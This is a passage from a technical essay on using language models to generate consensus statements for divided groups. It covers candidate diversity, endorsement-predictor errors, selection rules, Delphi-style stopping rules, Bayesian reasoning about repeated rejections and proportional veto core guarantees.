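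In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses, say five, with a probability for each. The user can also ask only for unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 10%. In creative writing, the method raised diversity, as measured by embeddings, to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary requests. Human annotators also found the results more varied, though for jokes a plain list was almost as varied.

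Switching between models helps too. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 18 models produce 50 answers per question. They scored each set by its coverage, the total quality of its distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. No model was best on every question. A program trained to pick a model for each question reached a coverage of 26.3%, above the best single model but below a perfect choice made with hindsight.

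| Study | Change in method | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Four diverse responses in one request | Sets with a traditional response | 15% | 60% |
| Zhang, Milli and colleagues | Four diverse responses in one request | Sets with a survival response | 30% | 53% |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | List of jokes in one request | Human-rated difference, from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 |
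| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | List of jokes with probabilities | Human-rated difference, from 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 3.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | Best model for each question, with hindsight | Coverage | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Instruction to write as a startling poet | Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 (not significant) |

The last row shows how embedding measures may overstate the variety of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, and all of them spread the responses out on embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea also fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that had a classifiable idea. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, so much of the measured variety may have been in the wording of the responses. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), two techniques that change a model's internals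 cut its repetition by only 2% to 7% on two creativity tests.

The gains in the Community Alignment study were in the values the responses expressed, not only in their wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also found that their method produced more of the valid answers to questions such as "Name a US state", with almost no loss of accuracy. These experiments give good reason to think that a varied set of candidates covers more possibilities. But none of them asked a divided group to endorse a statement, so they provide no evidence that a varied set more often contains one the group would accept.

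Designers of consensus systems have also tried varying what the model reads. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes fact-checking notes for the social media platform X. It generates 100 candidates per post by giving the model different subsets of the notes users have already proposed, in different orders. When training the 2022 consensus system, Bakker and colleagues similarly left out the opinions of up to two participants before generating a candidate. They found that the people left out were more likely to dissent from the result, so omitting opinions to vary the candidates can lower the hit rate.

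A direct test would give each group equal numbers of candidates from repeated sampling and from a single request for diverse statements. People would rate every candidate themselves, without a predictor. The test would compare how often each set contained at least one acceptable statement, since a diverse set can have a lower average rating and still succeed more often.

### Errors by the endorsement predictor

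Suppose the hit rate is 10% and the generator writes 16 candidates. The probability that at least one is acceptable is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. If the predictor picks an acceptable candidate 70% of the time when there is one, the group reads an acceptable statement 57% of the time. The 70% is an assumption, although De and colleagues report the same rate for picking the most helpful existing note on a post.

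The remaining 43% consists of 19% where the generator wrote no acceptable candidate and 24% where it wrote one but the predictor discarded it. So most failures in this example are selection failures. With 64 candidates and the same predictor, at least one candidate is almost always acceptable, but the success rate rises only to 70%, and nearly all the remaining failures occur because the predictor discards acceptable candidates. If the predictor were no better than chance, the success rate would be 10% however many candidates the generator wrote.

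Showing people more statements helps more than writing more. If each of the Habermas Machine's four batches of 16 has a 57% chance of producing an acceptable winner, and the batches succeed or fail independently, the group will see at least one acceptable statement 97% of the time. One batch of 64 with a single winner would take as much computation to generate and succeed 70% of the time. But the same predictor picks all four winners, so if it is wrong about a participant in the first batch, it will probably be wrong about the same participant in the other three. In the extreme case, where the predictor is always right about 70% of groups and always wrong about the rest, four batches also succeed only 70% of the time.

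One reason to expect such shared errors is that the Habermas Machine's predictor has only a short written text from each participant. As the smoking example showed, that text can be a poor guide to what the participant will accept. A predictor that relied on the literal wording of participant 2's opinion would score every ban limited to homes with children too low.

Predictors may also be least accurate when people disagree most. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the averages with scores from three kinds of automatic rater, including the reward models that developers use in training. The automatic scores tracked the human averages much less closely for responses that divided the raters. This is worrying for consensus systems, which are meant for divided groups. But part of the drop may be a statistical artefact, because responses that divide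 people tend to have middling averages, and correlations weaken when values lie close together. The human raters also judged the quality of the responses rather than whether they endorsed them, and the automatic raters were not predicting individual people's ratings.

A generator that lacks variety can also make the predictor worse. Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models to favour particular values, using choices between candidate responses. The training barely worked when the candidates were ordinary samples, even when these came from 21 different models. When the candidates were diverse sets from one model, the fine-tuned models beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time. An automatic judge made the choices, but the difficulty would be the same with people. If none of the training candidates appeals to faith, the data cannot show who would accept a statement that does. If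 a developer makes the generator more varied without retraining the predictor, the predictor may discard the new statements.

Designers could measure these losses by having participants rate one or two randomly chosen discards alongside the finalists. Over many groups, the share of these discards that people accept would show how many acceptable candidates the predictor rejects. Rating random discards would also avoid the bias of checking only winners, whose predicted scores tend to be too high because overestimated candidates are more likely to win.

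### Selection rules that pass over the least divisive statement

Even if the Habermas Machine predicted each person's reactions perfectly, the group might never read a statement that all five members would accept. The system combines the predicted reactions into one choice through a simulated election, where a majority can outvote a lone dissenter just as in the final vote.

Bakker and colleagues used a formula that covers a range of rules. If *u*ᵢ is the predicted agreement of person *i* in a group of *n*, the score of a candidate is

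*W* = [ (1/*n*) · Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α)).

At α = 0 this is the average. As α grows, low values count more, until only the least satisfied person matters. (At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the score is the geometric mean.) Suppose four people would rate statement X at 7 and the fifth would rate it at 2, while all five would rate statement Y at 5, or "somewhat agree".

| Rule | Score of X | Score of Y | Selected |
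| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0 (average) | 6.0 | 5.0 | X |
| α = 1 (geometric mean) | 5.4 | 5.0 | X |
| α = 2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | Y |
| α = ∞ (lowest rating) | 2.0 | 5.0 | Y |

Under a unanimity threshold, the first two rules discard the only acceptable statement. However, Bakker and colleagues compared rules in an experiment with people and found no reliable difference in average or lowest agreement. The 16 candidates may have been too alike for the rule to matter, since a candidate that everyone likes slightly more than the rest wins under every rule.

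The predictor's scores may also have been unsuitable for finding the least satisfied person. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores are comparable between participants, but training on pairwise comparisons does not fix the overall level of each person's scores. Adding ten to the dissenter's scores in the example changes the scores for X to 7, 7, 7, 7 and 12, and those for Y to 5, 5, 5, 5 and 15. The lowest score is now 7 for X and 5 for Y, so the rule meant to protect the dissenter selects the statement that the dissenter rejects. The shift does not change which statement the average rule selects, because it raises both averages by the same amount. Real shifts may be much smaller than ten.

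A better approach is to predict the probability that each person endorses a candidate, and choose the candidate most likely to meet the threshold. This requires a predictor trained on ratings rather than comparisons, such as the one De and colleagues built, which estimates the probability of each possible rating of a note. This approach can lead to a different choice than either the average rule or the lowest-score rule.

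| Candidate | Predicted chance of endorsement, by person | Average | Lowest | Chance that all five endorse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 20% | 83% | 20% | 19% |
| Q | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| R | 99%, 99%, 99%, 99%, 70% | 93% | 70% | 67% |

The average rule wrongly selects P over Q, since P has the higher average but is less likely to win unanimous support. The lowest-score rule wrongly selects Q over R because nobody is below 80% for Q, even though Q's five moderate risks of rejection add up to more than R's single larger one.

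## Stopping rules and what repeated failure shows

A system can always write another candidate after a group rejects the existing ones, so the meaning of "no consensus" depends on the stopping rule. A run may end because a statement reached the threshold, the system used up a fixed number of attempts or amount of time, the candidates stopped improving, people stopped changing their ratings, or the likely gain from another attempt didn't justify making it. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* advises researchers to set these conditions before collecting any data, to avoid making arbitrary decisions during the study.

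### Threshold reached

A search that stops when a statement meets the threshold proves that an acceptable statement exists, provided that the ratings are right. But the longer the search continues, the more chances people have to endorse something by mistake. Suppose four of five people would accept every candidate, while the fifth objects to all of them but mistakenly endorses one in 20. Each candidate then has a 5% chance of passing unanimously by error, and there is a 56% chance that the system will have stopped and announced a consensus by the 16th candidate.

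Asking the group to rate the winning statement again removes most of these errors. If the fifth person's mistakes are independent, only 5% of false winners will pass again. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum*, a Delphi study, used a similar safeguard from the second round on, requiring both 80% agreement and no significant change in answers since the previous round.

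### Budgets and deadlines

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, as in the Habermas Machine's two phases. Delphi panels usually have one too. A classic Delphi typically runs for two or three rounds (Shang, 2023, *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*). *Evaluation of the Development, Implementation, Maintenance, and Impact*, the protocol for a Delphi study of disease-surveillance tools in Malawi, stops work on a topic at 70% agreement or after three rounds, whichever comes first. The orthodontics study also allowed three rounds, because its designers expected experts to tire or drop out. That is a sensible reason to stop, but it doesn't indicate whether further rounds would have produced agreement. Running out of budget shows only that the group did not accept the candidates it rated.

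*From Divergence to Consensus* (Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles, 2025) describes an experiment in which a three-round limit would have been too short for some pairs. Thirty informatics students at the Hellenic Open University met online in pairs for 75 sessions to discuss, in Greek, questions such as whether healthcare should give priority to patients with healthy lifestyles. A language model read both opinions and proposed a consensus statement, which each person accepted or rejected. Anyone who rejected it explained why, and the model then chose one of five strategies for its next proposal, such as clearing up a misunderstanding, suggesting a compromise or reframing the question.

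With ChatGPT 4.0, no discussion needed more than three rounds, but with Mistral Large 2 and AI21 Jamba, some pairs agreed only in the fourth or fifth round. Under a three-round limit, those pairs would have been recorded as failures.

Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles do not report how many sessions ended without agreement, but their totals are consistent with some having done so. They measured how similar the accepted statement was to each participant's initial opinion, which should give 150 values for 75 pairs. They report 124: 50 for ChatGPT, 40 for Mistral and 34 for Jamba. The missing 26 values would correspond to 13 pairs, who may have failed to agree or left incomplete data.

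People may accept a fifth proposal because they want to finish, so late agreement doesn't always mean that the system found a better statement. The two models that sometimes needed more rounds also produced final statements less similar to the participants' initial opinions, with average similarities of 0.58 and 0.61 compared with 0.70 for ChatGPT. That could reflect fatigue, persuasion or a different style of writing. The setting also made agreement easy, because only two people had to agree and most of the questions offered a choice between two good things, such as digital technology and basic literacy in schools. "Do both" was often a possible answer.

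A time limit is harder to interpret than a fixed number of rounds, because the number of attempts depends on how fast the group works. Deeply divided groups probably take longer to read and criticise each draft, so they would get fewer attempts and fail more often even if acceptable statements were just as common among them. Deadlines can also affect what people accept. Someone who expects another draft has a reason to hold out for better terms, so an early rejection is weaker evidence than the rejection of a final offer.

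Human mediators have succeeded after many rejections. At Camp David in September 1978, American negotiators took successive drafts to the Egyptian and Israeli delegations over 13 days, and the talks ended with two signed framework agreements. The objections to each draft helped the Americans write the next one, so the chance of success could rise as the talks went on, even though the number of rejections by the second week gave good reason to expect failure. If a system instead draws its candidates independently, the hit rate stays the same however many the group has rejected. Camp David is famous because it succeeded, though, so it doesn't show how often a long series of rejected drafts ends in agreement.

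### No further improvement

Another rule is to stop when more work no longer seems to help. *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials*, a protocol for developing reporting guidelines, describes two planned Delphi rounds. Its committee may add a third after considering, among other things, whether another round is likely to yield further information. A consensus generator could similarly stop when its best score has not risen for some number of candidates.

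If the candidates are independent samples, such a plateau means very little. Take *n* candidates, followed by *m* more. Each of the *n* + *m* is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that none of the later ones beats the best of the earlier ones is

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

After 16 candidates, the next 16 will bring no improvement half the time, and after 64, the next 16 will bring none 80% of the time. These figures hold for any distribution of scores without ties, and ties make improvements rarer. Random sampling therefore normally produces a plateau, whether or not better statements exist.

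The choice of score also matters. A score that counts only endorsements will miss a participant's shift from "disagree" to "somewhat disagree", which may be the most useful information in the round.

When the system keeps revising one text, each draft is close to the last, and progress can plateau because every small change loses somebody's support. A statement with a different framing might still satisfy everyone. The system can check for this by starting again from several different framings. If all of them stall at a similar level, that is better evidence of a real obstacle than one long run of revisions.

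### Stable ratings

Delphi researchers have thought most carefully about stopping when people no longer change their answers. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) describes the standard procedure as continuing until the panel's responses show some stability. Consensus is how close the ratings are to one another in a given round, while stability is whether they change between rounds, so a panel's ratings can be close together but still changing, or far apart but stable. Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, points out that consensus is not the aim of the technique, and also reviews how researchers have measured dissent. In one variant, the policy Delphi, researchers deliberately look for disagreement and explore the reasons behind it.

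In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) asked 13 privacy experts to rate statements about how to test whether synthetic data, artificial records modelled on real ones, reveal personal information. They planned to stop when the ratings of every statement were stable, rather than when the experts reached consensus, because they wanted to avoid forcing the panel to agree and because a lasting division of opinion was a possible result.

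Pilgram and colleagues checked for consensus only after the ratings had stabilised. They used the interquartile range, which is the width of the interval containing the middle half of the ratings. A range of at most one point on the five-point scale counted as consensus, and a wider one as "stable plurality". After three rounds, the panel agreed with ten of the 11 remaining statements. The 11th proposed a cut-off for one kind of privacy leak. Most of the panel rated it near the middle of the scale, which Pilgram and colleagues called consensus on uncertainty.

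Pilgram and colleagues allowed for stable disagreement in their study but found none. This may be partly because they reworded or dropped statements between rounds, which could have removed the most divisive ones. They also acknowledge that some panellists may have wrongly believed the rounds would continue until the panel agreed.

A German study, *Development and consensus-based validation of a comprehensive population survey instrument*, reported stable disagreement. Its 26 experts, who included firefighters, soldiers, officials and church representatives, rated the relevance of possible questions for a survey on crisis preparedness. Ratings for seven questions were very widely spread in the first round. After targeted rewording, the ratings for five of them converged. The other two questions concerned state-ordered restrictions on movement and the deployment of the army without an explicit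 civilian request. Military and government panellists rated both as highly relevant, while church and lay panellists rated them lower. The researchers kept the two questions and marked them as disputed, following a rule set in advance.

The evidence that these two disagreements were stable is weaker than it looks. By the third round, the interquartile range for both questions had fallen to 1.30, while the five questions that settled had ranges of up to 1.4. The difference between the groups of experts is informative, but the spread of the ratings alone would not have distinguished these two questions from the five that settled.

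The five that settled are more relevant to a consensus generator. Most of the widest disagreements narrowed after the researchers changed the wording, although panellists also saw the group's earlier ratings, which may have moved some of them towards the middle. Stable ratings show only that people have made up their minds about a particular text, and they might accept a different one on the same issue. If a system replaces its text every round, its results can't show whether the original rejections were stable unless it puts an old statement to the group again.

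Statistical tests of stability can also mislead. Holey, Feeley and colleagues, in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, observe that the criteria for stopping Delphi studies are often subjective, and Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, call for statistical methods instead. But a common method tests for a change between two rounds and treats a non-significant result as stability, and a small panel can easily produce a non-significant result. Pilgram and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which tests for a shift in one direction. If five of 13 panellists raise their ratings and nobody lowers theirs, the exact version of this test gives *p* = 0.0625, so the statement counts as stable even though more than a third of the panel has moved towards agreement.

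The orthodontics study used McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who switched from agreement to disagreement with the number who switched the other way. If ten people switch in each direction, the test shows no change. Reporting how many people changed their answers would avoid this problem.

Dropouts can also distort the result. Shang cites attrition rates from 0% to 92% in classic Delphi studies and warns that dissenters may be the ones who leave, which creates a false impression of consensus.

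Some panels classify disagreements without waiting for stability. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* gave another round to statements with 70% to 85% agreement, but treated anything lower as a divergence of opinion. In *Position Statement on the Diagnosis, Treatment, and Response Evaluation to Systemic Therapies*, a cancer guideline, a steering committee examined each statement that failed in the first round. The committee rewrote a statement if it thought the wording was ambiguous, but left it unchanged for the second round if it thought the issue itself was controversial.

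The cancer committee tried to separate failed searches from genuine impossibilities, but its method can confirm its own mistakes, because a statement it wrongly calls controversial never gets the rewording that might have won people over. Handing the decision to a language model would not solve this. A model's conclusion that no consensus is possible is weak evidence when a participant's text can steer the model's output, a risk that *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) examines.

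### The probability that an acceptable statement exists

How much should a run of rejections lower our confidence that an acceptable statement exists? Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that one exists. If it does, *n* independent candidates all miss with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the hit rate. If it doesn't, they are certain to miss. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an acceptable statement exists after *n* misses is

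*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ / [ *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ + 1 − *p* ].

If the prior probability *p* that an acceptable statement exists is 50%, and each attempt is known to have a 5% chance of finding one if it does, the probability that one exists falls to 31% after 16 rejections and 0.6% after 100. On these assumptions, 100 rejections are close to proof that nothing acceptable exists.

But nobody knows the hit rate for a new group and a new question. One way to express this uncertainty is a Beta(0.1, 1) distribution, which treats very low hit rates as quite likely. It gives a 50% chance that *q* is below 0.1% and a 25% chance that it is below one in a million, but also a 26% chance that it is above 5%. To use it in the formula, we replace (1 − *q*)ⁿ with its average over the distribution, which is

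(1 / 1.1) × (2 / 2.1) × … × (*n* / (*n* + 0.1)).

| Candidates, all rejected | Probability that an acceptable statement exists, if *q* is known to be 5% | The same, if *q* is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 45% | 45% |
| 16 | 31% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Practically 0 | 32% |

The uncertain case has a higher mean hit rate than the other column, 9% against 5%, so the difference in results comes from the spread of possible hit rates. The first few misses make high hit rates unlikely. After that, if an acceptable statement exists, it is probably one that the generator almost never writes. Another miss is then almost equally likely whether or not the statement exists, so it is very weak evidence. The number of failures can therefore be a poor guide, since going from 100 rejections to 1,000 lowers the probability that an acceptable statement exists by only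 five percentage points.

Beta(0.1, 1) is an assumption, and a distribution with less weight near zero would also be reasonable. The result depends most on whether there is a minimum hit rate. If we knew that the generator writes an acceptable statement at least 1% of the time whenever one exists, 300 misses would lower the probability that one exists from 50% to below 5%. The evidence on repetitive models gives little support for such a minimum, since a model can very rarely produce a framing that people would accept.

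The starting value of *p* also matters. In the 2022 tests, the best model's statements had unanimous support in 41% of rounds. Apart from rating errors, an acceptable statement must have existed in all of those rounds, so *p* should be at least 41% for similar groups and questions. The tests provide no upper limit. Someone who starts at 90%, with the same uncertainty about the hit rate, will still be at 84% after 100 misses.

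It can be easier to think about the search as a whole. Let *s* be the probability that the entire process would have written an acceptable statement, shown it to the group and recorded its acceptance, if one existed. The formula becomes

*p*(1 − *s*) / [ *p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p* ].

A search must have an *s* of about 95% to lower the probability from 50% to 5%. The example in the previous section, with 16 candidates, a 10% hit rate and an imperfect predictor, succeeded 57% of the time, so a failure of that search lowers the probability only to 30%.

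Designers could estimate *s* by running their system on groups where someone has already found an acceptable statement and counting how often the system finds one too. The estimate would probably be too high, because groups with known solutions are likely to be easier.

### Expected gain below cost

A system can also stop when another attempt is no longer worthwhile. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, analysed a general version of this problem. A searcher has several sources, each with an unknown reward, and must pay a fee to find out what any one contains. The rewards are independent, and the searcher knows the probability distribution for each. Weitzman showed that the searcher can find the best order by calculating one number for each source, its reservation price, instead of comparing every possible sequence.

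The reservation price is the value *z* at which the searcher would be indifferent between taking *z* and paying to look. If looking costs *c* and the reward *x* has distribution *F*, then *z* solves

*c* = ∫ (*x* − *z*) d*F*(*x*), taken over all *x* above *z*.

The right-hand side is the expected improvement on *z*. *Optimal Search and One-Sided Search* (2015), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, gives a longer version that also discounts rewards for delay. The searcher first opens the source with the highest reservation price, and stops when the best reward so far is at least as high as every remaining reservation price.

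Suppose an acceptable consensus statement is worth 100 and falling back on a majority vote is worth 0. A source that costs *c* to try and succeeds with probability *h* then has a reservation price of 100 − *c*/*h*. If a generated candidate costs 1 to put to the group and has a 5% chance of success, its reservation price is 80. If a human mediator costs 30 and has a 40% chance, the mediator's reservation price is 25. The system should therefore try the generator first, even though the mediator is eight times as likely to succeed.

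Weitzman's assumptions, however, don't fit repeated sampling from one generator. If the rewards are independent and their distributions known, the system learns nothing about the next candidate from a miss. The next candidate's reservation price therefore stays at 80, and the system should keep sampling forever. But in practice, each miss lowers the chance that the next candidate will succeed. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, extended the theory to searchers who learn as they go and found that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of learning rules.

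If the system learns from each miss, the rule does give a stopping point. Suppose each try subtracts 1 from the total value and a success adds 100. Another candidate is then worth trying as long as its chance of success is above 1%. That chance is the probability that an acceptable statement exists, multiplied by the expected hit rate if one does. It falls with every miss, so a candidate that isn't worth trying now won't become worth trying later.

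The table below applies this rule to the two cases from the previous table, assuming for both a 50% starting probability that an acceptable statement exists and a mediator that would succeed in 80% of the groups that have one.

| | *q* known to be 5% | *q* uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses before the generator should stop | 28 | 4 |
| Probability that an acceptable statement still exists | 19% | 45% |
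| Mediator's chance of success | 15% | 36% |
| Is a mediator worth a cost of 30? | No | Yes |

When the hit rate is uncertain, the system should give up on the generator after only four misses, because they suggest that this generator is unlikely to succeed. But they are only slight evidence that nobody could succeed, so the group should call the mediator. When the hit rate is known, the system stops much later, and by then an acceptable statement is so unlikely that the group should go straight to a vote.

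The calculation assumes that the mediator's chance of finding an acceptable statement doesn't depend on how rarely the generator writes one. Statements that are hard for a model to find may also be hard for a person to find, which would weaken the case for the mediator.

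## Guarantees when statements can only be sampled

A long run of rejections would be much stronger evidence that no consensus statement exists if the generator's hit rate had a known minimum. Chooi and colleagues prove that such a minimum exists for one standard of common ground, the proportional veto core, regardless of people's preferences or the generator used. But a statement can meet this standard without anyone endorsing it, so the result is of limited help in interpreting a missing consensus.

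### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) starts with an example of 100 people choosing between options a, b and c. Sixty rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects a, which forty people like least. That may be right for choosing a president, but if the options are meeting times, a leaves the hall half empty, while most people could probably attend at b.

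In 1978 Mueller proposed that people take turns to strike out the option they like least. The economist Hervé Moulin extended this veto to coalitions in 1981. With *m* options and *n* people, a coalition of *k* people can veto

*v* = ⌈*mk*/*n*⌉ − 1

options, which is the largest whole number below its proportional share. The coalition blocks an option if all its members prefer the same *m* − *v* other options to it. In the example, each bloc can veto one option. The forty block a and the sixty block c. That leaves b as the only member of the proportional veto core, the set of options that no coalition blocks.

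Moulin proved that this core is never empty. He also proved that any rule that gives coalitions more power, based only on their size, will sometimes eliminate every option. For example, suppose two people have opposite preferences over two options. Each person's proportional share is one option, so if both used their full share, they would eliminate both options.

### Measuring a share of an infinite set

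Nobody can count the options when they include every possible statement. Chooi and colleagues therefore measure a set of statements by its probability under the generator. If μ(*S*) is the probability that a fresh candidate belongs to the set *S*, a coalition *T* blocks a statement when all its members prefer everything in some set *S* to that statement, and

μ(*S*) > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

The ε-core contains the statements that no coalition blocks. The number ε is a margin that makes blocking harder, so a larger ε gives minorities less protection.

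With ten people, a coalition of three and ε = 0.05, the three can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and the generator writes something from that set more than 75% of the time. They can therefore block it if the set has a probability of 80% but not if it has 72%, although 72% would be enough if ε were zero. They also can't block it if each of them prefers 80% of the generator's output to the statement but the alternatives all three prefer make up only 40% of the output.

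The critical ε of a statement is the smallest margin at which no coalition blocks it. If no coalition has a stronger objection to a statement than the three people's 72%, its critical ε is 0.02. Lower values mean better common ground by this standard.

Without a margin (ε = 0), the core can be empty even when everyone ranks the statements the same way. Suppose the generator writes statement 1 with probability 1/2, statement 2 with probability 1/4, and so on forever, and everyone prefers higher-numbered statements. The whole group can then block any statement, because it only needs a better statement that has a probability above zero, and the next statement always meets that condition.

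### Why the core has a minimum hit rate

Chooi and colleagues prove that a newly sampled statement is in the ε-core with probability at least ε. In the proof, the *n* people take turns, and each vetoes the statements they like least among those that remain, up to a total probability of (1 − ε)/*n*. Eliminating a very common statement may take several people's vetoes. The vetoes add up to 1 − ε, so the remaining statements have a total probability of at least ε.

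No coalition can block a surviving statement. With ten people and ε = 0.1, each person vetoes 9% of the probability, so any three people veto 27%. To block a survivor, all three would have to prefer every statement in some set with a probability above 80%. But nobody vetoes a statement they prefer to one that is still available, and a survivor is always available. All 27% of their vetoes must therefore fall outside the preferred set, which is impossible because less than 20% of the probability lies there. The same argument applies to a coalition of any size.

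For this standard, the hit rate is therefore at least ε, so the usual formula gives the number of samples needed. With ε = 0.1, 29 candidates include a member of the core at least 95% of the time. With 16 candidates, ε must be about 0.17 for the same confidence.

### Recognising a member of the core

The system still has to identify which of its samples is in the core. Chooi and colleagues give a simple algorithm. It draws a large number of statements, picks a person at random, removes that person's least favourite of the remaining statements, and repeats the last two steps until one statement is left. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, it draws

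(8/ε²) · log( (32/(ε²δ)) · log(32/(ε²δ)) )

statements. With ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 10,800 statements and almost as many requests for someone's least favourite. The number is the same for a town or a country, because it doesn't depend on how many people there are.

Nobody can realistically pick the worst of 10,000 statements. Comparing two at a time is easier, but the algorithm would need about 58 million comparisons. An endorsement predictor would have to make most of them, so the guarantee would cover the predicted preferences instead of the real ones.

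The number of statements needed grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the margin ε takes about four times as many. Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this growth. Suppose the generator writes only two statements, and half of the people prefer each. If one statement's probability is slightly above 0.5 + ε, the people who prefer it can block the other, so only the more common statement is in the core. Finding the core then means working out which statement is slightly more common. Like detecting a slight bias in a coin, this takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. The same argument applies to the number of questions put to people, with a nearly even split of opinion in place of the nearly even generator.

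### What a budget of 16 buys

If we ignore constants and logarithms, a budget of *N* samples gives a margin of about 1/√*N*, so 16 samples give ε = 0.25. The table applies this to a group of five. Each entry is the share of the generator's output that a coalition must prefer to a statement to block that statement.

| Samples | ε | One person | Two people | Three people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
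| 4 | 0.5 | Cannot block | Cannot block | More than 90% |
| 16 | 0.25 | Cannot block | More than 85% | More than 65% |
| 64 | 0.125 | More than 92.5% | More than 72.5% | More than 52.5% |
| 400 | 0.05 | More than 85% | More than 65% | More than 45% |

With 16 samples, one person in five has no protection, even against the statement they like least of all those the generator writes. A guarantee this weak is of little use to a system meant to produce unanimous endorsement. The Habermas Machine lacks even this guarantee, because it chooses among its 16 candidates by the Schulze method, which can override a minority.

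The constants weaken the proven guarantee further. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1,470 statements to reach ε = 0.25. Even ε = 1, where no coalition can block anything, requires 67, so the theorem gives no guarantee for 16 samples. These are worst-case figures, and real preferences may require far fewer samples.

### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested small samples with simulated people. For each of six political topics, a language model wrote one statement from the point of view of each of 100 fictional Americans, then ranked all 100 statements as each of 100 such people would. The researchers gave various selection methods only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the critical ε of each chosen statement for all 100 voters and 100 statements.

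One method was veto by consumption, which Ianovski and Kondratev devised so that voting order would not affect the result. All voters "eat" their lowest-ranked statement at the same speed and move up their lists as statements disappear. Other methods asked a language model to write a new common-ground statement.

| Method | Mean critical ε, abortion | Range of means, other five topics | Abortion, conservative voters only |
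| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000–0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0040 | – |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0460 | – |
| New statement, model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0045–0.0200 | 0.2775 |
| New statement, model reads 20 voter profiles | 0.0030 | 0.0040–0.0105 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0072–0.0108 | 0.1751 |

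Twenty samples were therefore enough for veto by consumption to find statements that were almost always in the core or extremely close to it. But on five of the six topics, a statement picked at random was also close to the core, with a mean of about 0.01. The standard was easy to meet on those topics, so we can learn little from those results about how well the methods find agreement. The simulated voters also only ranked statements, and nobody asked them whether they would accept any.

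Given only the topic of abortion, a model wrote statements that suited the mixed population fairly well but were worse for conservatives than a random choice from the conservatives' own statements. Giving the model profiles of 20 voters improved the result, but it was still far worse than the one from veto by consumption. A search may therefore be more likely to fail for a group whose views differ from those of the general public.

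### A standard that someone can always meet

Since the core with a margin is never empty, a rule built on it can't report that consensus is impossible. It returns a statement even when none is acceptable. For example, it returns the even split of the 100 units, which A rejects. To report an impossibility, a rule needs an absolute threshold and information about which statements people accept.

The core can also exclude statements that nearly everyone accepts. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which almost all voters approve almost all options, but the only option in the core has no approvals. This can happen with ten people and 11 statements. Suppose each person ranks a different one of the first ten statements last, everyone ranks the 11th second to last, and everyone endorses all but their bottom two. Each person can veto one statement,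 so together they block the first ten, which have nine endorsements each. Only the 11th, which has no endorsements, is left in the core. If the threshold for consensus is 90%, ten statements meet it, and the search fails only because the selection rule excludes them.

Dong and colleagues want a rule for deciding which options a group consents to, so they collect approvals as well as rankings and allow the answer to be "none". In one of their rules, people can't help to block an option they approve of, but unpopular options can still pass. In nine data sets from surveys about real elections, the least popular option that passed under this rule typically had the approval of only 4% of voters. Their approval-weighted rule gives coalitions more power against options with fewer supporters, and every option that passes has the approval of at least half of the voters.

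The approval-weighted rule returns nothing when applied to the 11 statements. It blocks the 11th for lack of support and each of the others because one person in ten ranks it last. This rule can therefore return an empty result when nothing qualifies, but here it does so even though ten statements each have 90% support, so an empty result has to be interpreted in light of the threshold used.

### Dependence on the generator

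How often the generator produces each kind of statement also affects how much power each coalition has. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral summaries as interchangeable, the Schulze method selects the insult, because its result doesn't depend on how many copies of the neutral summary there are. Under the veto core, even a small minority can block the insult, because that minority prefers the other 99% of the output.

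The same mechanism can work against a minority if the generator is biased. Suppose a generator for the 100-unit problem writes only splits that give A between 60 and 100 units, all equally often. The core is then 80 units for A and 20 for B. A can block the even split because A prefers every split the generator writes to that one. The generator never writes the splits that B would accept, so they add nothing to B's power to object.

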